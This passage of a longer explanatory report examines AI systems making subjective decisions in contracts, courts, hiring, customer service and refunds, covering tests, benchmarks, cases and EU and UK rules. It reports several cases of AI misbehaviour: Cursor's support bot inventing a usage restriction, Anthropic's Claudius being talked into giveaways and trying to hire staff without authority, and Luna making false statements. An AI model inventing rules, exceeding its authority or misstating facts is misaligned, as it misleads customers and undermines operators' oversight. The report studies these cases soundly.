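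Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and law students did barely better. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts so that other terms supported a different answer, the models' predictions changed to match. The models still did well when they repeated the test on more than 100 further contracts of different types.

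The models averaged 88%, but they were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Even on those deals, they beat every human group. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

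The models predicted well, but these results are weaker evidence of good judgement, because the parties had already decided how to balance their interests and the models only had to work out what they chose. Arbel and Hoffman argue that if models can recover terms the parties wrote, they can probably recover many that the parties would have written had they thought of it. That is plausible for a standard price or deadline. But if the shop's owner has never thought about customers in hospital, there may be no existing answer to recover, and someone has to make the choice for the first time.

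### What changes the decision

Panels show how often a model agrees with people. Researchers find out which considerations affect its answer by changing one fact at a time, a controlled form of consistency test. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago did this with judicial decisions.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Posner and Saran gave the four resulting versions of the case to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

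Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in the earlier experiment, whereas sympathy influenced the professional judges. The two researchers then tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy, but neither worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their summary of the work, describes GPT-4o as acknowledging the sympathetic facts and then dismissing them as legally irrelevant. The summary, which Claude drafted and the professors lightly edited, attributes this to the model's architecture, but the experiment shows only that the prompts they tried had no effect on one model.

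Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (January 2026), used newer models and a legal question with a clearer answer. Each model played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident claim. One version of the task applied a firm rule, and the other applied a standard that gave the judge more discretion. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time in both versions. Human judges had given inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

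The models look excellent by the formula's standards because they show no noise and, if the law supplies the true value, no bias. Posner is less impressed, and pointed out in the lecture that law students also apply the law rigidly. He asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from a loose standard may be using the discretion the standard was meant to give. In Dworkin's terms, the judge has weak discretion and may be exercising it well.

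The judges' sensitivity to sympathy could likewise be a weakness that the law tries to exclude, or it could come from experience of where strict application of the law does harm. The experiment can't be used to tell which, because it has no independent measure of a good judgment. Thirty-one judges is also a small sample to represent the profession.

The model's decision in the shop case depends on the shop's instructions. If the policy waives the deadline "in exceptional circumstances", the hospital stay becomes relevant, so even a model that considers only the rules might pay. If the policy mentions no exceptions, an experienced manager may still bend it for a woman who was in hospital, but a model that behaved like GPT-4o would not. A shop that wants leniency would have to test whether its model shows any, since telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy made no difference.

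An agent's decision also shouldn't depend on how a customer phrases her request. Jonathan Choi argues in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, a forthcoming article, that LLMs' judgments are highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, the method of processing the output and the choice of model. Arbel and Hoffman, who cite him, found the opposite in the contracts they examined, where differently trained models kept giving the same answer under various prompts. This may be partly because rewording a question is unlikely to change the answer when everything in a contract points to the usual term, but could change it when the arguments are nearly equal. Many subjective decisions are that close, so a shop would learn most by testing its agent with reworded versions of its hardest requests.

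### Knowing when to ask

An agent with imperfect judgement would be much safer if it could recognise close cases and escalate them to a person. One simple method is to run each case several times, with different wording or different models, and escalate whenever the answers differ.

Escalating cases to a human when AI answers vary would catch noisy models but miss questions on which people disagree and the model doesn't. In the choice-of-law experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each always gave the same answer to questions that divided human judges, so their answers would have triggered no escalation. In the contract results, models got about four in ten of the idiosyncratic terms wrong. If different models tend to make the same mistakes on those terms, their agreement will look like confidence.

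A shop could instead have a panel of its managers decide a sample of old requests, note the features of those they disagree on, and tell the agent to escalate new requests with the same features. This takes the managers' time and finds only the kinds of difficulty already in the sample. Anthropic's finding that Claude Code stops to ask more often on complex tasks is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Claude stopped on the right ones.

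### What happened after the interview

The best evidence on later outcomes comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies. They randomly assigned applicants in the Philippines, who were seeking entry-level customer service jobs, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

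**Human recruiters made every hiring decision in all three groups.** They first reviewed the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills. Anna worked from the same interview guide as the recruiters and chose its own follow-up questions. The experiment therefore tests how well an AI gathers information for a subjective decision, not whether an AI should decide whom to hire.

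The company received 70,884 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that the researchers randomised 67,056 of them and that the main comparison covers the 53,660 assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. The results for that comparison were:

| Outcome | AI interviewer compared with human interviewer |
|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 9.73% against 8.70%, a relative rise of 12% |
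| Applicants who started the job | 18% more |
| Applicants still employed after a month | 17% more |
| Among those who accepted an offer, the chance of starting | 6% higher |
| Among those who accepted an offer, the chance of staying a month | 6% higher |

The company's own recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on interview quality, offers and retention. The gain in offers is about one more for every 97 applicants. The last two rows matter most for judging quality. If Anna had merely made weak candidates look good, the company would have made more offers, but the extra recruits should have dropped out faster, and they did not. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

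Jabarian and Henkel think the AI helped because it was more consistent. In 42% of its interviews, it covered enough of the required topics and opened and closed naturally, compared with 39% for human interviewers. In the newer version of their paper, they argue that when many recruiters share a company's interviews, differences in how they conduct them add noise to the information, and that the AI reduces this noise while still adapting to each applicant.

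Some of the improvement in hiring could instead come from more careful human decisions. Recruiters who reviewed a human-led interview had always conducted it themselves, whereas they first saw the AI-led interviews when reviewing them. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they also took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews. They gave these interviews higher scores but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. A company might get this extra care without the AI by having a second recruiter review each interview.

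Applicants seemed content with being interviewed by AI. Of those offered a choice, 78% picked the AI, and applicants interviewed by it reported gender discrimination about half as often (3.30% against 5.98%). But 5% of applicants in the AI group ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in 7% of interviews.

The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there on 1 August 2025, after the study was complete, along with a renewed research partnership. The experiment was large, and the researchers registered it in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely.

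The outcomes have the same gap as the shop's records, because nobody knows how the roughly nine in ten applicants who received no offer would have done in the job. Staying for a month is also a modest standard for a good hire, and it doesn't measure whether the company treated the rejected applicants fairly.

### When many firms use the same model

The tests so far compare one model with one group of people. A model can pass all of them and still cause harm if many organisations adopt it, because they will all make the same mistakes about the same people. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this algorithmic monoculture (*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, 2021), after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

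Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same model, and it gives the same answer to the same file, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's error rate is 20% either way, so no employer would notice the difference by checking its own decisions.

Human recruiters aren't fully independent either, because they share prejudices and read the same advice. The true figure without AI therefore lies between those two. But among thousands of recruiters, some won't share even a widespread prejudice, and an applicant who keeps trying may find one of them.

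Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that employers can be worse off when they share an algorithm. In their model, two firms hire from one pool of candidates, and each ranks them using either a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate recruiters. The firms pick in random order, each taking the highest available candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, and any mistake in the ranking affects both firms. If the second firm uses its own recruiters, their separate judgement may correct the mistake.

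When two firms can use the same hiring algorithm, and it is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, they can still make worse hires overall by both adopting it than by both keeping their recruiters. At some levels of accuracy this happens even though each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is worthwhile. A firm that tests a model only against its own staff can't detect the problem.

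Buying models from different companies may not restore the variety. Arbel and Hoffman present agreement among differently trained models as a strength, and it was one for predicting contract terms, because the models were usually right. In hiring or lending, the same agreement would mean that an applicant rejected by one employer's or lender's model has a lower chance of being accepted by the next.

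### Does a machine judge, or only calculate?

Some philosophers and computer scientists would object to this way of testing, because they think a machine that matched every panel would still not be exercising judgement.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He accepted that computers might reach correct decisions in some legal or psychiatric cases. Even then, he objected, they would do so on grounds that no human being should accept, because they do not share the human experience that such decisions concern.

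In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning". He reserves "judgment" for deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Someone who judges knows that her description of the world can be wrong and cares whether it is. On this account, an AI refund agent processes the word "hospital" without understanding what it is to be ill, and it has nothing at stake if it refuses a sick woman a refund.

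Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, applies a similar argument to the law. Even an AI that accurately predicted how a good judge would decide would do so through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of the use of LLMs to interpret legal documents, argues that any person or computer can put words on a page, but that a legitimate act of interpretation takes something more. Arbel and Hoffman quote its claim that no experiment can establish whether such methods give correct results, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth, and they designed their hidden contract terms to answer that claim.

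The reply to this objection is that AI should be judged by its performance. A shop hiring a clerk looks at how she handles cases and doesn't ask for proof that she truly understands illness. People's reasons are also less transparent than the objection assumes. Posner warns that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but he describes a similar gap between how human judges publicly justify their rulings and how they reach them. A hidden process should therefore count against human judges too if it disqualifies AI.

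Part of this dispute can be tested. If Smith is right that models handle descriptions without understanding the situation behind them, they should do worst on unusual cases. The contract experiment partly fits that prediction, since accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about 60% on idiosyncratic terms. But the lawyers, who presumably do understand contracts, did even worse on those terms. Understanding may be necessary for judgement in Smith's sense without giving a person an advantage in a particular task.

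The performance reply works best where someone can measure performance. It is convincing for hidden contract terms and job retention, but much less so for the hospital refund, where panels may disagree and outcomes don't show what the shop owes. When two answers are both defensible, a customer who loses can still ask who weighed her reasons and who will answer for the result. Whether that entitles her to a human decision is a moral question, which better scores on these tests would not resolve.

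## What do companies let AI decide about their customers?

A customer who wants to know who is accountable for a decision also needs to know what the company allowed its AI to do. Some companies let their AI only answer questions, while others let it send money or run a shop. The table ranks the main powers by how much authority each one needs, using the shop with the 30-day refund window as an example.

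| What the AI may do | In the refund case | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Tells the customer what the returns policy is | Hardly at all if the policy is clear, but a good deal if she asks whether a hospital stay is "exceptional" |
| Look up an account | Finds her order and its date | Hardly at all, once it knows who she is |
| Change an account | Corrects her address or records a return | Rarely, if she asked for the change and the policy permits it |
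| Pay money | Sends her £80 | When the evidence for her claim is doubtful |
| Grant an exception | Waives the deadline | Always, because the rule alone says no |
| Refuse her or close her account | Turns her down, or bars her for returning too much | Whenever the rule leaves room, as in how many returns are too many |

A company can move down this list one step at a time. Furnished Finder, which lists rental homes, has an AI assistant that can start with basic questions, according to TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff*. The company is considering letting the assistant see customers' accounts and then change them, for example by updating a rental's calendar. In a survey by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, 58% of customers who use generative AI had already used it to complete a task on their behalf.

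A decision that takes more judgement doesn't necessarily require more authority. To issue a refund on day 12, an agent needs access to payments but little judgement, because it only has to apply the rule. A refusal may take a lot of judgement but no system access, because the agent only has to write "no". So even if a shop keeps its agent away from accounts and payments, the agent can still decide against customers.

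### When an answer works as a decision

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot's reply that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with a rule that nobody could apply after travelling.

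Moffatt bought two flights for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they did not accept.

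The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

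This is one small-claims decision, and Air Canada argued its case poorly. It didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used or produce the contract terms it relied on. Another company might do better with a clear warning or a well-drafted contract. But Rivers's main reason would apply to any software, since he saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page.

The airline had a clear rule and the chatbot got it wrong, so the chatbot exercised no judgement. Employees made the subjective decision later, when they decided whether to honour a mistaken promise to a bereaved customer. Their involvement didn't help Moffatt, who had to go to an outside tribunal to get the money.

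In April 2025, a support bot made the opposite mistake and invented a restriction. Users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, were being logged out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that those who contacted support got an email from "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new policy. One email, quoted by eWeek, called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature".

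Sam was an AI bot, and Cursor had no such policy. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which relays a report by The Register, identifies the cause as a fault in how the software managed sessions. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but Goldman doesn't say how many.

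The policy that Cursor's bot invented had the same effect as a refusal. Anyone who believed it would stop asking for a repair and have no reason to report a fault the company needed to know about. Cursor's customers discovered the mistake by comparing their experiences on public forums. A woman who hears from a shop's agent that illness never extends the deadline probably won't find others who were told the same thing.

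Both companies could have caught these errors by checking the bots' answers against their policies. That check wouldn't work for a decision the policy leaves open, such as whether to give a customer a discount.

### The shopkeeper that gave too much away

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

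Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It was much worse at refusing discounts. Employees talked it into giving out many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money.

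Any one of these discounts might have been reasonable, but there were too many. A person approving them one at a time could have found each request acceptable and still let the shop lose money. A limit on the total would have been more useful.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had better tools for research and for keeping track of customers. Another AI agent, Seymour Cash, was added as its manager and was meant to stop the giveaways.

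After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of the item. A manager who looked only at the discount figures would have missed that much of the generosity had shifted to refunds and store credits.

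The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of Cash. Claudius and Cash ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. A company that has one AI agent approve another's refunds could have this problem too, because a customer's story that persuades the first agent will probably persuade the second.

Anthropic had more success when it gave Claudius a procedure to follow. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before making an offer, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. Better instructions also reduced the unwise discounts. Anthropic made many changes at once and had no comparison shop, so the effect of each one is unknown. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which may partly explain the later results.

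People still had to intervene. The two agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of January's onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs has since moved on to shops that serve the public. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where an AI agent called Luna handles pricing, stock, hiring and customer relations while people greet shoppers and fill the shelves. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs Luna's two full-time workers and guarantees their wages, so they should be paid even if Luna makes mistakes.

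OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements about the store and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry's summary is AI-generated and omits how often such things happened, so it is weak evidence about how well Luna runs the shop.

### Testing whether an agent follows company policy

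A company can test a customer service agent before customers use it. The best-known test is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

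In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent has to find out what she wants, apply the shop's rules, tell her how much each option would save, and record only the return.

The score for each attempt is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

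The first is 1 if the records end up exactly as they should. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, in this case the two amounts. The conversation can take any course that leads to the right result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking a rule, for instance by recording a return before the customer has confirmed it.

They also measured how consistently an agent gets the same task right, using pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged across the tasks. If a shop's agent handles a request correctly 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that eight customers with that request all get the right result is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

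Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with k. This measure suits someone who can test ten pieces of code and keep the one that works, but a customer requesting a refund usually gets only one answer.

To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run the task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out in what share of the possible groups of k attempts every attempt succeeded:

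C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, there are 28 possible pairs of attempts, and both attempts succeeded in 15 of them. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 15/28, or about 0.54.

The 0.43 above applies only if every task is equally hard. An agent that handles nine tasks in ten perfectly and always fails the tenth also succeeds 90% of the time, but its pass^8 is 0.9. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, was in between. It succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

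Failures concentrated in certain kinds of request are better for the company than failures scattered at random, even if the average rate is the same. A shop can find the kinds of request its agent usually gets wrong and send them to a clerk, which it can't do if the agent fails one request in ten for no visible reason.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and researchers have since made the test harder. τ²-bench adds a telecoms company where the customer can also act, so the agent may have to talk her through repairing her own phone (*MUA-RL*, 2025). In τ³-bench Banking, the agent has to search guides, FAQ pages and compliance procedures for the relevant policy (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). This is closer to a real company, where the rules seldom fit in one short document.

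*Learning on the Job* (July 2026) puts published results for leading models at around 25% on a single attempt at the banking tasks. Even with the key documents in their instructions, the best models reached only about 40%, so finding the policy was only part of the difficulty. Newer models may well score higher.

The tests also have faults. *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese version, points out that τ-bench still contains some tasks with no solution or more than one right result, and that τ-bench's method of combining scores overestimates some models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers behaved differently from real people on the 165 original tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. A τ-bench score is therefore a rough guide to how a company's agent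 would do with real customers.

A more basic limitation of τ-bench for studying subjective decisions is that it excludes cases where competent people could disagree. Yao and colleagues rewrote each task until they were certain that it had only one correct outcome, so that a computer could score it without human judgement. They were right to do this for a test of rule-following. A high score suggests that an agent can handle the 95 in 100 refund requests that depend only on the date, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle the other five, which are like the hospital case, or whether it would resist a persistent customer who wants a free tungsten cube.

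### What customers and service managers tell Gartner

Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers, both consumers and business buyers, in February and March 2026. Half said that their interactions are easier when companies use generative AI, and 87% said that it is essential for such companies to offer a way to reach a human. Customers who were unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person if needed might change their minds.

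The two figures are compatible. A customer can like getting a quick answer about her delivery and still want a person available when something goes wrong. Most applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment picked the AI interviewer when they had the choice, so people who value having a human option may not often use it. We also can't tell from the 87% what customers would give up to have that option. Survey respondents can call it essential without giving anything up, and they might answer differently if the human came with a higher price or an hour's wait.

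Gartner also asked 321 heads of customer service about staffing in September and October 2025. In February, Gartner (2026) reported that 20% had reduced staff because of AI, and that most had kept staffing steady while supporting more customers. In April, Gartner (2026) reported, apparently from the same survey, that 31% had made or planned AI-related layoffs up to early 2027, 63% were shrinking their frontline teams by not replacing people who left, and 85% were giving human agents more responsibilities.

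The 63% figure is hard to reconcile with a majority keeping staffing steady. It may include planned cuts as well as completed ones, but Gartner doesn't explain the difference in its announcements. The safest conclusion is that in late 2025 many service managers expected to employ fewer people, but only a minority had cut jobs because of AI.

Gartner predicts that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. It doesn't explain in its announcement how it reached this number. Gartner also sells advice on how to manage the change, so it benefits if executives believe that cutting staff too fast is a mistake. The prediction could still be right, but it is much weaker evidence than the surveys.

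Klarna, a payments company, is a common example of such a reversal. Amiram Shachar told Goldman that Klarna had abandoned a plan to replace all its human service agents after complaints that its chatbot was making things up. Shachar runs a security company and his account is second-hand, so it isn't a reliable guide to Klarna's reasons.

### A right to reach a person

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) gives some customers a right to reach a human. It has applied since 19 June 2026 to financial services that people buy at a distance, such as online or by phone. These services include banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments.

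If a company explains its product through a chatbot, an automated adviser or a similar tool, the customer can ask to talk to a person before signing the contract. The company must provide one for free during its business hours. According to Arthur Cox (2026), an Irish law firm, the person must use the same language as the information the company gives before the sale.

The right is weaker once the customer has signed. She can then ask for a person only "in justified cases" and only if this doesn't place an undue burden on the company. The directive's introduction mentions contract renewals, major difficulties for the customer, and a need for further explanation of the terms. Whether a difficulty is major may itself be a subjective decision, so a company and its customer could easily disagree about whether she has the right to talk to a person.

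The directive's rules on explaining products also don't apply where an EU law for a particular sector already has such rules, as the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance sales do. This makes the right narrower in practice than the list of financial services suggests.

EU governments had to pass their own laws to put the directive into effect, and not all did so in time. The Law Society Gazette's *Stronger protection comes in for financial-product purchases* (2026) reported on 3 July that Ireland had signed its rules into law, more than six months after the deadline for publishing them.

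Reaching a person under these rules is different from having a person decide. *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (European Parliament, 2023), a summary of the directive, states that the purpose of human intervention is to help customers understand how a contract would affect their finances. If a bank's automated system rejects a customer's application for a savings account, an employee who explains the terms well could satisfy the rule on explanations without having any power to reverse the refusal. Separate data protection rules on automated decisions can require a person who is able to change the outcome.

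Outside financial services, it is less clear whether customers in the EU can insist on dealing with a human. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reports that a European Commission review found no such right that applies in all sectors when a company uses a chatbot. But two Dutch regulators, the privacy authority AP and the competition authority ACM, said in October 2025 that companies with customer service chatbots must always offer the option of talking to a human employee.

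Regulators argue that consumer law already requires companies to communicate with customers directly and effectively, according to DutchNews' *Chatbots can't replace human customer service staff* (2025). The Digital Services Act explicitly requires a non-automated way to get in touch, but only from online platforms and similar services. The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to make the requirement explicit for other businesses. Until that law is in force, a company that sells jackets could argue that a good chatbot is direct and effective enough.

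Another part of the 2023 directive does affect ordinary online shops. Where EU law gives customers a period to withdraw from a purchase, sellers must now provide an easy online function for doing so. Customers who use it in time don't need to give a reason, so neither an employee nor an AI agent has to judge one. This protects them better than access to a person would, but only until the period ends.

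### What a good escalation passes on

If an AI agent transfers a case to a person, the result depends heavily on what information the agent passes on. TechTarget recommends including the transcript, the account history, what the AI has already done, why it is escalating, suggested next steps, and any warnings about risk or policy. Otherwise the customer has to start again with someone who knows nothing about her case.

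For the jacket, a useful handover might contain:

- the woman's messages and the hospital letter in full, not a summary of them;
- her order and her record of returns;
- anything the agent has already told her or done, including any promise, since Air Canada's case shows that the shop may have to keep it;
- the question for the clerk, which is whether a hospital stay justifies waiving the deadline by one day;
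- the limits on the clerk's choice, such as whether she can offer store credit instead of £80.

The agent's own suggestion is the hardest item to handle. It saves time in simple cases, but a clerk who reads "recommend refusal" first may look for reasons to agree. In subjective cases, the shop could hide the suggestion until the clerk has recorded her own view. This would take longer, but only for the few cases that the rules don't settle.

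The agent must also recognise when to hand a case to a person. Gartner advises companies to let AI attempt a solution only when its confidence is high, and not to make it a mandatory first step for every problem. A model can be confident about a question people disagree on, so the shop should also list some cases that always go to a person, such as illness or bereavement, and let customers ask for a person.

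The case should then go to someone with the authority to decide it. A clerk who can only repeat the policy will have to refuse the woman or pass her on again, even if the agent has sent a perfect file.

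## Where does AI decide about jobs, credit, health care and benefits?

Who can change an AI system's answer matters more when a wrong decision leaves someone without a job, a loan, medical care or the money they live on. In all four areas, the organisation can usually name a person who formally decides. It is much harder to find out how often that person changes the system's answer, because few organisations publish the figure.

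### Jobs: who reads the low scores?

Employers mostly use automated tools early in hiring, before an applicant has met anyone. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 UK employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator. According to its *Key findings* chapter, their tools score CVs, written applications, answers to interview questions and how people play behavioural games. Some evaluate an applicant's language and tone in a video interview to predict personality.

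The ICO gives the example of a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 places on its graduate and apprentice schemes. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each would need about 333 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, which helps explain why the company wants a score.

Some employers also start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically reject anyone who gives the wrong answer. This isn't a decision in the ICO's sense, and neither is the rule about payment cards, but a score for "adaptability" is.

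Most employers told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager formally decides what to do with the scores. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the software has in effect rejected the red candidates by itself, rather than only supporting her decision.

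Reviewing only the high scores also means that the manager will probably never discover a good candidate with a red mark, though she can remove a weak one with a green mark from the shortlist. In the Philippine interview experiment, by contrast, human recruiters made every hiring decision, including the rejections.

The ICO doesn't report how often managers overruled a score, because it studied employers' procedures and not their results. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The employers that volunteered to talk to the ICO may be more careful than most, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

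The ICO allows employers either to have a person properly consider every candidate or to let the software decide and give applicants the legal safeguards for automated decisions, such as a way to contest the result. Employers that didn't think they were automating decisions had not set up those safeguards, although many had an ordinary procedure for challenging a rejection. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the end of March.

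### Mobley v. Workday

If software in effect rejects an applicant, the company that sold it may share responsibility with the employer. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main US case testing this idea. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), citing Reuters, calls it the first lawsuit to broadly challenge the algorithms behind AI screening.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. Workday sells personnel software and says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that he was rejected every time, in some cases within hours.

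Mobley's claims rest on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if no one meant to discriminate. For the age claim, he must show a significant disadvantage, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disadvantage.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes Workday's court filings, lists the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job. Fetch searches for earlier applicants whom a recruiter might consider.

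Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions challenged in the suit. Its customers choose which features to turn on, and it says most have never used Candidate Skills Match. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools evaluate only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age.

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let other claims proceed. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that recommends some candidates and rejects others, which she described as "participating in the decision-making process". In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she compared the rote kind to a spreadsheet an employer uses to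 sort applicants by age. Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent if its product did only that. Lin is applying US discrimination law and the ICO is applying UK data protection law, but they make nearly the same distinction.

In that order, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020, so that they could decide whether to join his age claim. They qualify if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and the result was not a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the application automatically. A "low" label could therefore be enough, even if a recruiter was free to ignore it. Workday objected that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might qualify. Lin answered that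 an allegation of widespread discrimination was not a reason to withhold notice.

More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit, but that is weak evidence that the tools discriminate. At that stage, Lin asked only whether Mobley had made substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position.

She has since ruled on several disputes about the law:

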